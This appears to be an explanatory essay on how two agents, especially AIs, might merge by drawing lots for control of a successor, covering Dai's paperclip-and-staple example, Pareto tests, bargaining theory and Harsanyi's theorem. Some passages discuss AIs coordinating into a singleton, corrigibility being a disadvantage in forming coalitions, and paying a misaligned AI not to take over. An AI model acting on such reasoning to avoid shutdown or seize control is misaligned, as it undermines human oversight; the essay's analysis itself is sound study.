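# Merging agents by a lottery over who controls the successor

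## Where the idea of drawing lots for control came from

Two agents that want incompatible things, and can each get in the other's way, may fight, with the winner taking whatever the fight has not destroyed. They can also trade, each giving up things it values less for things it values more, or split what there is, so that each has a guaranteed share to use as it likes. Or they can merge by handing everything they own to one new agent, the successor. A merger ends the conflict for good because only one agent remains, but the two parties first have to decide what the successor will want. One way is to draw lots and have the successor pursue only the winner's goal.

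The idea of a lottery over who controls the successor came from an exchange about artificial intelligence that began in 2008. Most of the discussion since then has taken place in mailing-list messages and forum comments. Its vocabulary is older and comes from economics and decision theory.

A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. One unit on that scale is a util. Agents rarely know for certain what their actions will lead to, so decision theorists model their choices as choices between *lotteries*. A lottery is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so even crossing the road is a lottery. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent gets 1 util from success and 0 from failure, and has a 30% chance of success,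 its expected utility is 0.3 utils. In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility.

Any deal between two agents gives each of them an expected utility. A deal lies on the *Pareto frontier* if no other available deal would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Two agents who settle for a deal below the frontier have missed an available improvement. A deal on the frontier can still be unfair, because it can give one agent everything.

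Economists also distinguish between judging a deal *ex ante*, before chance decides the outcome, and *ex post*, afterwards. If two children toss a coin for a cake, each has an even chance of the whole cake ex ante, but ex post one has the cake and the other has nothing. A rule that settles group decisions this way, by picking one member at random and letting that member's preferences decide everything, is called *random dictatorship*. A lottery over successors is a random dictatorship in which the prize is everything both parties own.

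### Trade or merge

The idea of merging AIs entered this discussion through Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer who wrote for SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent machines. *trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with two corporations that want to cooperate, either by trading or by becoming one company. Trading partners have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss good deals because each knows things that the other does not. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the larger company has higher agency costs, the expense of getting managers and employees to serve the owners' interests instead of their own.

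Two AIs face the same choice, but Dai thought the balance would tip heavily toward merging. They could build a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If the two functions are U₁ and U₂, the new one is

U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂,

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the two sides agree on. Call this a *compromise function*. For many pairs of goals it works well. If one AI cares mostly about what happens on planets and the other mostly about what happens around stars, a successor with a compromise function will give each of them most of what it wanted, and the two never have to haggle over particular planets.

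Dai thought merging would be more efficient than trade because it requires less checking. Trading partners have to keep watching each other for as long as they trade, and proving what program an existing AI is running looks hard. In a merger, both AIs watch the new one being built and verify once that it will optimize the function they agreed on. The new AI has no agency costs because it has no employees with purposes of their own. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent without rivals.

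Minds that cannot physically merge might achieve nearly the same result if they can modify themselves. A group of them can agree that each will adopt the common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that everyone has done it. Dai noted that when only two such blocs remain, no third party is left to verify the change, so the process may end with two blocs instead of a singleton.

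The argument depends on some large assumptions. One, which Dai acknowledged, is that an intelligent agent is fundamentally an optimizer. Dai had argued against that view before, but suggested that it might still hold for the goals that remain once an agent has dealt with those that don't fit it, such as answering philosophical questions. Another assumption is that each AI has a utility function that somebody can read and copy into a new machine. A neural network has no explicit utility function in its code. Two such AIs could still inspect each other's construction, but they would have trouble interpreting what they found.

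Even so, the expectation that AIs will merge has lasted. A later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, treats merging as likely and draws two consequences. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that powerful robots would keep the peace among themselves by law, and that the same law would protect the property of humans living in a kind of retirement. The first consequence is that AIs able to combine their utility functions do not need law to keep the peace, so work on preserving human legal institutions for their use is probably futile. The second is that an AI that lets people shut it down or modify it seemingly cannot merge with one that does not, so this safety feature would keep it out of coalitions that its competitors can join.

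### Paperclips and staples

Less than two months after the first message, Dai (2008) found a case in which the compromise function fails. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* describes one AI whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips and another whose only goal is to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 util if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise.

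The two AIs cannot both succeed, since two shares of 60% add up to 120%, but they can both fail, which gives them a reason to cooperate. They would both fail if they fought a war that devastated them both. They would also both fail if each took half the universe, as most people would suggest first, because 50% is below the threshold for either of them. Any split that gives one AI its 60% leaves the other with at most 40%, which is no better for it than surrendering. The first AI can't compensate the second in some other way, because the second values only staples in that quantity, and the first cannot supply them and still reach its own goal.

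If the two AIs merge by building a successor whose utility function is the plain sum of theirs, the successor gets 1 util if paperclips reach 60% and 1 util if staples do. At most one of these can happen, so it can never get more than 1. To illustrate with figures that are not Dai's, suppose a successor in control of everything would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip target if it tried, and an 89% chance of reaching the staple target, perhaps because staples need slightly scarcer metal. Trying for paperclips then has an expected utility of 0.90 and trying for staples 0.89, so the successor would always put all its resources into paperclips, even though the chances differ by only one percentage point.

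The staple AI can do this calculation in advance. It sees that the merger would leave it with nothing, and it refuses. In Dai's judgement it should agree only if the merger gives it something close to a 50% chance of success by its own lights. (That figure fits two AIs of about equal strength; one that expected to lose most wars would presumably settle for less.)

Changing the weights does not make the deal acceptable to both AIs. If staples count for slightly more in the sum, the successor switches to making only staples, and the paperclip AI refuses instead. With the figures above, the two plans are exactly equal at one weight, about 0.497 on paperclips. A successor with that weight has no reason to prefer either plan, or to choose each with equal probability. Its choice depends on how it breaks ties, and the slightest change in the price of metal would make it choose one plan outright.

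Dai made the refusal conditional on both AIs knowing the chances of success before they merge. If neither knew which item would be easier to make, and each thought its own as likely to be easier as the other's, the summed function could be acceptable to both. Each would be accepting a roughly even chance that the successor would favor its item, as it would with a coin toss.

When they do know, the obstacle is expected utility theory. An agent that maximizes expected utility can never rank a 50/50 mixture of two outcomes above both outcomes, because the mixture's value is the average of their values. Yet the two AIs would agree only to a successor that prefers the mixture both to a certainty of paperclips and to a certainty of staples. So two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational one but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. Dai took this as a sign that the standard theory,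 which was made to guide individuals, does not suit an agent that has to represent a group. In the same message, Dai gives a second example, about a locked safe, in which the two AIs differ in their beliefs rather than their goals.

### A coin in place of a compromise

Years later, Dai's example appeared again on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion now takes place. A commenter there recalled first reacting to it with the idea that both AIs could hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and have a new AI built to maximize whichever of the two utility functions the coin picked. The commenter thought this solved the problem in general.

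In the commenter's version, the AIs hand over their power before tossing the coin, so the loser has nothing left to fight with. If they tossed the coin first, the loser would still have its factories and weapons when it learned it would get nothing, and it would have every reason to fight.

To compare the arrangements, take the figures from before and add a war in which each AI has a 35% chance of winning and reaching its target, with a 30% chance that both are ruined. These are the expected utilities, again with invented numbers:

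| Arrangement | Paperclip AI | Staple AI |
|---|---|---|
| Half the universe each | 0 | 0 |
| War | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Successor that maximizes the sum | 0.90 | 0 |
| Fair coin, then a successor with the winner's goal | 0.45 | 0.445 |

The coin toss is the only arrangement in the table that both AIs prefer to war. Its entire advantage comes from avoiding the 30% of cases in which war would have ruined everyone. The successor is also an ordinary maximizer with one goal, and it pursues paperclips or staples as single-mindedly as the original AI would have. Anything odd about the deal lies in the pair's preference for a coin toss over either certain result, which conflicts with the independence axiom, a rule of rational choice.

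The phrase "in general" may overstate how far the solution applies beyond an example built around a threshold. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who comments on these forums as cousin it, says some bargains between merging AIs require coin flips to choose which agent to become, but he expects that AIs with realistically complicated preferences will usually do best with a compromise function and no coin flips.

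Another early proposal on LessWrong used a random draw for a different purpose, to make an AI represent a group of people. Each person would get an AI with their own utility function, and on a fixed date one of these AIs, chosen at random, would take over the universe. Until then the AIs would negotiate, with help to enforce whatever they agreed. The draw would decide the outcome only if the talks failed, in which case each person would still have an equal chance of getting everything. If the talks succeeded, it would make no difference who won, because every AI would already have committed itself to the same plan. The proposer had little doubt that this was fair, since it gave everyone the same bargaining power. One commenter objected that people could program their AIs to demand twice what they wanted and then concede half of it in return for favours. Another doubted that anyone who had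 worked hard for power would agree to start on equal terms with everyone else.

In the paperclip case, the parties give up very little by drawing lots, because an even split was worth nothing to either of them. Most conflicts are different. When several agents each hold some power, the world usually ends up with some of what each of them values, and if one of them has badly mistaken values, the others can limit the damage or at least do something better with their own shares. A draw puts the whole world under one set of values, and the people who live with the result may have had no part in the deal. How many of the benefits of having many value holders would survive a draw? Is the deal fair if both sides had the same chance beforehand but one ends up with nothing?

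## When a coin flip is the best deal available

Two agents should draw lots for control only if no compromise over the same resources would give both of them more expected utility than the draw. The paperclip and staple AIs had no such compromise, because each needed 60% of the universe. For other pairs, there is an exact and simple geometric test.

### The test

We can plot every possible deal between two agents, Alice and Bob, as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Two of these points represent Alice's ideal world, in which a successor with all the resources pursues only her goal, and Bob's, in which it pursues only his.

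Lotteries add more points to the set of feasible deals. If Alice and Bob toss a fair coin between two deals, each expects the average of what the two deals would give, so the toss lies halfway along the straight line between the two points. By changing the odds, they can reach any other point on that line. The set is therefore *convex*, meaning it contains the whole line between any two of its points. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the same geometry to a person torn between several moral theories, treating the theories as if they were bargaining with one another. Their "random dictator point" is the point reached by following a theory drawn at random.

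Utility scales have no natural zero or unit, because adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes none of its choices. We can therefore set each agent's scale so that its own ideal world is worth 1 and the other's is worth 0. Worse outcomes, such as a ruinous war, could leave both agents below 0. Alice's ideal world is then the point (1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 1). A draw that Alice wins with probability p gives her an expected utility of p and Bob 1 − p, so the two add up to 1 whatever the odds.

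This gives the test. **A draw in which both agents have some chance is Pareto optimal ex ante exactly when no feasible outcome has utilities that add up to more than 1.**

For one half of the proof, suppose that no outcome has a total above 1. The total for a lottery is an average of the totals for its outcomes, so no lottery has a total above 1 either. A deal that improved on the draw would give one agent more and the other no less, which would raise the total above 1. No such deal exists, so the draw is Pareto optimal.

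For the other half, suppose that some outcome X gives Alice a and Bob b, and that a + b = 1 + s, where s is greater than 0. Alice and Bob can agree to carry out X with a small probability ε and otherwise to draw lots, with the odds of the draw adjusted so that Alice's overall expected utility is still exactly p. The total for this new deal is

ε(1 + s) + (1 − ε) = 1 + εs.

Alice gets p, as before, and Bob gets 1 − p + εs, which is more than the original draw gave him. The original draw was therefore not Pareto optimal.

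The second half matters because X need not appeal to both agents by itself. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the two ideal worlds are joined by a compromise worth 0.7 to each agent, for a total of 1.4. Both agents prefer it to a fair coin flip, which gives them 0.5 each. But if Alice is strong enough that the draw would give her a 90% chance, she would reject the compromise alone. She could still agree to a lottery with a two-thirds chance of her ideal world and a one-third chance of the compromise, which gives her the same 0.9 and raises Bob's share from 0.1 to about 0.23. A single good compromise therefore makes a draw between the two ideal worlds wasteful at any odds.

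The test also works without rescaling. The draw is Pareto optimal if there are two positive weights, one for each agent, that make the two ideal worlds tie for the highest weighted sum of utilities any outcome can reach. If no such weights exist, some other deal beats the draw. On the rescaled graph the two weights have to be equal, which is why the simple total was enough. For the paperclip and staple AIs, the tie came at a weight of about 0.497 on paperclips. Such a tie produces a *flat stretch* of the Pareto frontier, a straight part along which the weighted sum stays the same. The sum therefore can't determine which point on the stretch to choose, and a draw can be used instead.

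A similar rule holds for more than two agents, at least when there are finitely many basic outcomes to mix. A lottery that gives every agent some chance of winning is Pareto optimal exactly when a single set of positive weights on the agents' utilities makes all their ideal worlds tie for the highest weighted sum. If every agent gets utility 1 from its own ideal world and 0 from the others', this again means that no outcome has a total utility above 1.

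That condition becomes harder to meet as the number of agents grows. A compromise between two agents beats the draw if it gives them more than half of their ideal on average, but among ten agents it only has to give them more than a tenth. A compromise also doesn't have to include everyone. Suppose two agents out of three could share a world worth 0.7 to each of them and nothing to the third. The group could give that world a two-thirds chance and the third agent's ideal world a one-third chance. The two partners would then expect about 0.47 each, instead of the 0.33 from an equal three-way draw, and the third agent would still expect 0.33.

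### Sharing out the universe

When the agents are fighting over resources that they could divide, whether a coin flip is better than an even split depends on how much each agent gains from having more. Let an agent's utility be its share of the resources raised to some power k, so that owning everything is worth 1 and owning nothing is worth 0. The table compares an even split with a fair coin flip for all the resources.

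| Power k | Each agent's utility from an even split | Each agent's utility from a fair coin | Certain share that is worth as much as the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 71% |

With k = 1/2, the first half of the universe is worth much more to an agent than the second half. Economists call such an agent *risk-averse* in resources. It would accept a guaranteed quarter of the universe instead of an even chance at all of it, so any split that gives each agent more than a quarter is better for both than a coin flip.

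With k = 1, each agent is *risk-neutral*, so twice the resources are worth twice as much. The utilities from any split that uses up the resources then add up to 1, so every such split is on the Pareto frontier, and so is the coin flip. A guaranteed 30% of the resources is worth the same as a 30% chance of getting all of them, so the agents gain nothing by tossing a coin.

The coin is strictly better than the even split only with k = 2. Each agent is then *risk-seeking* and would need 71% of the universe to give up an even chance of getting all of it, but two agents can't both have 71%. A goal with a threshold, like the 60% in the paperclip case, has a similar effect, because resources are worth little below the threshold.

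The agents may have different curves. Suppose Alice has k = 1/2 and Bob has k = 2. If she takes 27% and he takes 73%, her utility is about 0.52 and his is about 0.53, so both do better than with a fair coin. Bob likes gambling, but Alice dislikes it enough to accept a sure 27% in place of an even chance at everything. With curves of this family, a lottery is Pareto optimal only if neither agent's k is below 1.

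The exact tie at k = 1 may look wrong to people who would much rather split than toss a coin. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a donor who can't decide whether poverty or animal welfare matters more and is inclined to give some money to each. Their bargaining model can justify a split even if the good done by each cause is proportional to the money it gets, but in that case a weighted coin flip that sends the whole budget to one cause is equally good under the model. They doubt that people who want to split would accept the coin flip, and conclude that either such people do not really value the results in proportion to the money, or splitting is no better than giving everything to one cause. Anyone who finds a lottery over successors obviously worse than a split faces the same choice. If the parties are truly risk-neutral, the lottery is no worse for them, although it may be worse for somebody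 else.

### The coin as a minimum

Even when a coin flip is wasteful, economists who study bargaining treat it as the least that a reasonable deal should give each side. *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (de Clippel, 2004) states this condition, called *midpoint domination*. Suppose each player in turn picks the outcome that is best for itself, as long as nobody else ends up worse off than if the talks had failed. The midpoint is the average of these outcomes. A bargaining rule satisfies midpoint domination if it always gives every player at least as much as the midpoint does.

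Random dictatorship, in which one player chosen at random gets all the power, would give everyone exactly the midpoint. De Clippel regards this as the natural starting point for players of equal bargaining ability, and thinks it needs amending only because of "its lack of efficiency". Most bargaining rules can then be understood as different ways to share the gains left over when the midpoint falls short of the Pareto frontier.

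The rule named after the mathematician Howard Raiffa does this in steps. It treats the midpoint as a partial agreement, works out a new midpoint from there, and repeats. Take two agents with k = 1/2 who would each get 0 if the talks failed. The first midpoint gives them 0.5 each. If Alice then had all the power but had to leave Bob his 0.5, she could reach 0.87, and so could Bob in her place, so the next midpoint gives each of them about 0.68. One more round gives 0.707, almost exactly the value of an even split. The *Nash bargaining solution*, the most widely used rule, picks the deal with the highest product of the players' gains over having no deal, which here gives the even split in a single step. De Clippel proved that, under mild conditions, the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies both midpoint domination and a second requirement: an agreement must remain the solution if the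 fallback moves part of the way toward it. *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) starts from five standard requirements, including midpoint domination, and derives a rule that first gives every player its midpoint and then divides the remainder equally.

When the frontier is a straight line between two ideal worlds, its midpoint is already Pareto optimal. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, notes that every standard bargaining solution satisfies midpoint domination when the feasible set is a triangle, as it is in this case. "Standard" covers any rule that treats the players alike, leaves no improvement available to all of them, and does not depend on the choice of utility scale. All such rules must therefore give the players the same expected utilities as a fair coin flip. Economists who disagree about how to divide a surplus would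 still agree about the paperclip and staple AIs, as long as the two had equally bad prospects without a deal.

### Would a coalition pick a leader at random?

These results help with a dispute between Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, and Cole Wyeth, who defends a more traditional theory of rational agents. In 2025, Ngo proposed that an intelligent agent is best understood as a coalition of *subagents*, smaller agents inside it that compete and cooperate. Wyeth replied that a coalition whose members keep bargaining looks unstable. He said the subagents might choose a leader at random, and the coalition would then behave like an ordinary agent with one goal. Ngo answered that choosing a leader at random is "very far from the Pareto frontier".

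Ngo's answer is right if the subagents have a compromise with a total well above 1. They usually do when they want different things that fit into one life. A person who wants both to sleep and to eat has time for both, and a coin flip that gave every hour to one of them would serve that person badly. But his answer doesn't hold for random leaders in general, because a random leader is exactly on the frontier if the subagents are risk-neutral about a single divisible resource.

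Wyeth was talking about stability, so he doesn't need the draw to be on the frontier of all imaginable deals. He could instead assume that the better deals lose too much value in practice. If a compromise is worth 0.7 to each side, but the parties waste 30% of that on haggling and watching each other, each side gets 0.49, slightly less than the 0.5 it expects from a fair coin. But the subagents could also avoid the haggling by handing control to a single successor with a compromise function, so Wyeth has to assume that they can agree on a random leader but can't build that successor.

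In the discussion under his 2025 proposal, Ngo pointed out that agents often can't read each other's goals and can only ask. If the merged agent is going to average their utility functions, each of them gains by exaggerating. He wanted to study mergers that the parties could build from the agents they already have. That restriction rules out many attractive compromises, which brings a lottery closer to being the best remaining option. A lottery with fixed odds also gives no one a reason to lie about their goals, because a lie would matter only if the liar won, and then the successor would pursue the wrong goal. Ngo still expected each party to keep some power and accept the resulting waste, partly because the loser of a coin toss would have a strong incentive to back out.

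In the same discussion, Vladimir Slepnev argues that realistic AIs will seldom need coin flips because of the shape of the frontier. Merging AIs would insist on reaching the frontier, since otherwise they could both do better. Where the frontier curves, some compromise function determines the point they agree on, and they need a coin flip only where it is flat. His prediction holds only if having many goals curves the frontier at the point where the parties settle.

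An example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt shows how combining decisions can work better than tossing a coin for each. Jenny is evenly divided between two moral theories and faces two unrelated decisions. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or use it to reduce the risk of human extinction. One theory gives great weight to the decision about money and little to the one about killing, and the other theory does the reverse. If Jenny takes the decisions separately, the theories conflict on each, and under the bargaining model she should toss a coin both times. If she takes them together, she can follow each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight. On a scale where the best combination according to each theory is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, the two coin tosses are worth 0.5 under both theories, while the trade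 is worth 0.95 under both.

Two merging AIs settle everything at once, so they have as much room for trades of this kind as anyone could, which favors Slepnev's prediction. But a finite number of trades produces a frontier with corners joined by straight edges, not a smooth curve, and parties of unequal strength may well settle on an edge. They may not need a coin even there. If the edge is straight because one resource is worth a constant amount per unit to both of them, they can reach any point on it by dividing that resource. They need a coin only if no such division produces the point they settle on, as with the staples.

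### Giving everything to whoever is cheaper to satisfy

To illustrate his doubts about merging, Ngo described two agents, Alice and Bob, who both want cake, with no diminishing returns. A weighted sum of their utilities fails them as it failed the paperclip and staple AIs. Another commenter disagreed, and thought that truly risk-neutral agents should be glad to have a successor that gives all the cake to whichever of them turns out to take fewer resources to supply.

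Suppose the successor will have 120 units of resources. One agent's cakes will take 1 unit each to make and the other's will take 2, and before the merger each agent thinks its own cakes are equally likely to take 1 unit or 2.

| Deal | Cakes each agent expects |
|---|---|
| Even split of the resources | 45 |
| Fair coin for control | 45 |
| Everything to the cheaper agent | 60 |

With a split, each agent has 60 units, which buy either 60 cakes or 30, for an average of 45. With a coin flip, each agent has a half chance of control, which is worth either 120 cakes or 60, so the average is again 45. The third deal spends nothing on the expensive kind of cake, so each agent has a half chance of 120 cakes, for an average of 60. An agent's ideal world is worth 90 cakes on average, so this deal gives each agent two-thirds of its ideal. The two shares add up to 1.33, so the coin flip fails the test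 even though both agents are risk-neutral.

As with Dai's summed function, the deal works only while neither agent knows which of them it will favor. If both already know that Alice's cakes are cheaper, her ideal world contains 120 cakes and Bob's contains 60, no division of the resources has a total above 1, and the coin is Pareto optimal again. The gain also depends on how much the costs might differ. If one kind of cake cost only 1% more than the other, the deal would hardly be worth arranging. One of the two agents still ends up with nothing, though which one depends on the costs instead of a coin flip.

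Ngo accepted the commenter's points but said that the approach quickly fails once the bargaining is even slightly less idealized. The example shows one way this could happen. The successor's choice depends on small differences in cost, so both agents have an interest in how it measures those differences, and an agent that secretly knows its own cakes will be cheap could take everything.

### How AIs value resources

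Whether AIs would benefit from a coin flip therefore depends a good deal on whether each extra unit of resources is worth less to them than the last. Participants in the 2025 discussion disagreed about this too. Ngo was optimistic about bargaining because the universe is large enough to go around, but that is reassuring mainly if an agent can satisfy most of its wishes with a small part of it. Another participant was not persuaded, and gave most of the weight to values that keep growing in proportion to resources.

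Developers may be able to influence the answer. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that companies should train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that people could pay a misaligned AI to cooperate instead of rebelling. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half of it as payment. They prefer an AI whose utility from wealth w, in dollars, is

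u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This utility rises quickly and then levels off just below 1, so such an AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the whole universe. Two such AIs would have no reason to draw lots for a universe they could divide. Half of it would give each of them almost exactly the same utility as all of it, so their total utility would be close to 2, the maximum for any deal. A coin flip would give them an expected total of only about 1.

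Thornley and MacAskill also ask whether a clever AI would reason its way out of these odd preferences. They think it would not, because the preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, so the standard schemes for draining money from an inconsistent agent would not work on it. They are less sure that caution learned from small bets in training would carry over to a real chance of taking power.

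Evidence on that second point is mixed. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports training four open models, two Qwen and two Gemma, to behave like a written description of a character with this kind of risk aversion. The main test used a format absent from the training, a menu of options with explicit probabilities. On that test, the Gemma models matched a copy given the description in its prompt, while the Qwen models improved much less. The ranking changed when the researchers changed the form of the decisions, for instance by replacing the numbers with words such as "likely". The best character-trained Qwen models then made the suitably cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples, but for Gemma the example-trained models did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious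 and turned down favorable bets close to the point of indifference.

Models without such training have moved toward risk neutrality. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15. They estimated the guaranteed amount at which each model would be indifferent, which was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Their method gives 9.49 for a perfectly risk-neutral chooser. Many of the newest models seem to calculate the expected amount and choose the larger one, whatever the tokens stand for. Claude Opus 5 remained more cautious, so greater capability does not seem to lead inevitably to risk neutrality.

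Taken at face value, the newer models' answers put them in the middle row of the table of powers, where a coin and a split are equally good. But these answers are weak evidence about a merger. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, did not try to separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it valued the goods on offer, and warn that choices between lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent. A merger would also depend on what the AI wants the resources for, and its caution may not extend to those goals. In the experiments by Dhoot and colleagues, the Gemma models' trained caution carried over strongly from money to computing time, but only weakly to gambles over how many lives to save.

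## Whether a coin-flip merger produces a rational agent

As a pair, the paperclip and staple AIs will agree to a coin toss over who controls the successor, but not to a successor guaranteed to make paperclips or one guaranteed to make staples. No agent that maximizes expected utility could prefer the toss to both of its possible outcomes. Whether this counts against the merger depends partly on which agent has to be rational, the pair that arranges the toss or the resulting successor.

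### The independence axiom

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists the four axioms of expected utility theory in a standard form. Three require that an agent can compare any two prospects, that its rankings aren't circular, and that a small enough chance of a much better or much worse prospect never overturns a strict preference. The fourth, the *independence axiom*, requires that if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better. An agent that satisfies all four behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Forum writers call such an agent "VNM-rational", after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who first proved a result of this kind.

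The axiom rules out the pair's ranking in two lines. Let A be at least as good as B, and mix a half chance of A into both:

½A + ½A is at least as good as ½B + ½A.

The left side is simply A, so the fair coin on the right cannot be better than A.

The axiom is consistent with a risk-seeking agent preferring a coin toss for everything to a sure half. A commenter on Richard Ngo's 2025 proposal raised this preference as an objection, using an agent whose utility is the square of its money. For that agent, a fair coin toss for $2 or nothing is worth 2 utils on average, while a sure $1 is worth only 1. But the axiom applies to comparisons between a gamble and its own outcomes, and a sure $1 is not an outcome of this coin toss. The agent would still prefer a sure $2 to any gamble between $2 and nothing.

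### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi applied these axioms to groups. Suppose that each member of a group satisfies them and that the group's own ranking does too. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one prospect above another if the first is at least as good for every member and better for someone. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. Under these conditions, the successor to merging AIs would have a compromise utility function with fixed weights.

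Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. In a slightly simplified version, Ann might get an apple and Bob might get a strawberry. Compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives both of them their fruit and tails gives them nothing. In the other, heads gives Ann her apple and tails gives Bob his strawberry. Each of them has a half chance of fruit in both cases, so neither cares which toss takes place, and by unanimity the group must not care either. Since the group maximizes expected utility, the two tosses must have the same average for it. If U is the group's utility and nothing for anyone is worth 0, then

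½U(both) + ½ · 0 = ½U(Ann only) + ½U(Bob only),

and so U(both) = U(Ann only) + U(Bob only). A similar comparison shows that U(Ann only) is proportional to how much Ann herself values the apple, and likewise for Bob. The group's utility is therefore Ann's times one constant plus Bob's times another.

A merged agent of this kind can't insist on a fair draw. Even at the one weight where it values paperclips and staples equally, it is indifferent between a 50/50 toss, a 99/1 toss and no toss, so it would skip the toss for any benefit, however small.

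The theorem also requires the members to agree about probabilities, as *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) showed. Dai's example of the locked safe shows how disagreement can block a merger. Two AIs can each pay $1 to try one combination. The contents are worth 3 utils to each, and a dollar spent elsewhere is worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 utils from a try, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge even though they want the same thing. In Critch's later work, such parties bet their influence on the questions they disagree about, so whoever predicts better ends up with more of it.

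Allowing the group to leave some options unranked does not justify a preference for the coin toss. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, found that such a group judges by a set of utilitarian rules instead of a single one. It might not rank paperclips, staples and the toss against one another, and could then toss a coin without contradicting itself. But it couldn't rank the toss above both paperclips and staples, because no rule in the set would do so.

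### Choosing among rational successors

The usual defence of a coin-flip merger is that the toss happens before the successor exists, so no single agent ever has to prefer a mixture. Each possible successor is an ordinary maximizer, and the toss only determines which one the parties build.

A comment under *Complete Class* (2018), a post about how agent-like pieces can come to act as one agent, turns this into a recipe for reaching any point on the Pareto frontier:

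1. Give the successor a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. This reaches every point that is the only best one for some set of weights.
2. Where a weighted sum leaves a tie, add a second function to break it, as in "maximize U + V, and among equals maximize U". This reaches some of the points at the ends of flat stretches.
3. Choose at random among successors of these kinds. This reaches the points in between.

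The second step matters if, for example, Alice has put all the weight on her own utility. Many worlds may be equally perfect for her, and her successor needs some reason to pick the one that is also best for Bob.

Another commenter thought the second step unnecessary. If the frontier consists of straight edges joined at corners, each corner is the unique maximum of some weighted sum, and every other point is a mixture of corners. In Alice's case, a tiny positive weight on Bob's utility would replace the tie-break. The first commenter had in mind a frontier where a straight edge runs smoothly into a curve, as on a running track. The point where they meet is not a corner, and the only weighted sum maximized there is tied along the whole straight edge. The two agreed that this makes no difference if there are finitely many basic outcomes.

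The parties can also draw between different weightings of their goals, instead of between the goals themselves. In the earlier example, the compromise is worth 0.7 to both Alice and Bob, and Alice is strong enough to demand an expected utility of 0.9. A successor that gives her utility a weight of 0.8 and Bob's 0.2 chooses her ideal world, which scores 0.80 against 0.70 for the compromise. A successor with equal weights chooses the compromise, which scores 0.70 against 0.50. If the parties draw between these two weightings, with a two-thirds chance of the first, Alice gets her 0.9. They can't get the same result by averaging the weights, because Alice's average weight is 0.7, at which the two worlds tie and the successor could pick either. One forum commenter therefore argued that the parties should bargain over a probability distribution over weights, then draw the actual weights from it.

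### Dai's objection to the coin

Dai agreed that this works but didn't think it answered the question. The exchange took place under *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post arguing that an AI acting for humanity must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, since otherwise it may choose something worse for everyone. Dai proposed also requiring that the AI leave nobody with a lower expected utility than they would have had without it. Two agents who each need 90% of the universe, and each have a 30% chance of winning it in a war, would then need an AI that prefers a 50/50 lottery between them to a certain win for either one.

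When a commenter offered the coin flip as a solution, Dai replied that the two agents themselves choose the mixture they want, and the coin and the successor only carry it out. The successor does not embody their joint preferences, and an expected-utility maximizer would not have preferences that can be carried out only by tossing a coin to pick an AI.

Much of this disagreement is about words. Both sides expect the parties to accept the toss, refuse either result if it is offered as a certainty, and end up with a single-minded successor. "The merged agent" is rational in the standard sense if the term means the successor, but not if it means the pair. Another commenter asked whether "joint preferences" had a definition, which seems the right question.

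Dai made a related argument that does concern behavior. *A fungibility theorem* (2013), by a forum writer called Nisan, builds on Stuart Armstrong's result that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the values at stake. Nisan took this as a reason to become a maximizer. Dai answered that the right weights depend on which options are available, so a fixed weighted sum cannot match a fair bargainer's choices across situations.

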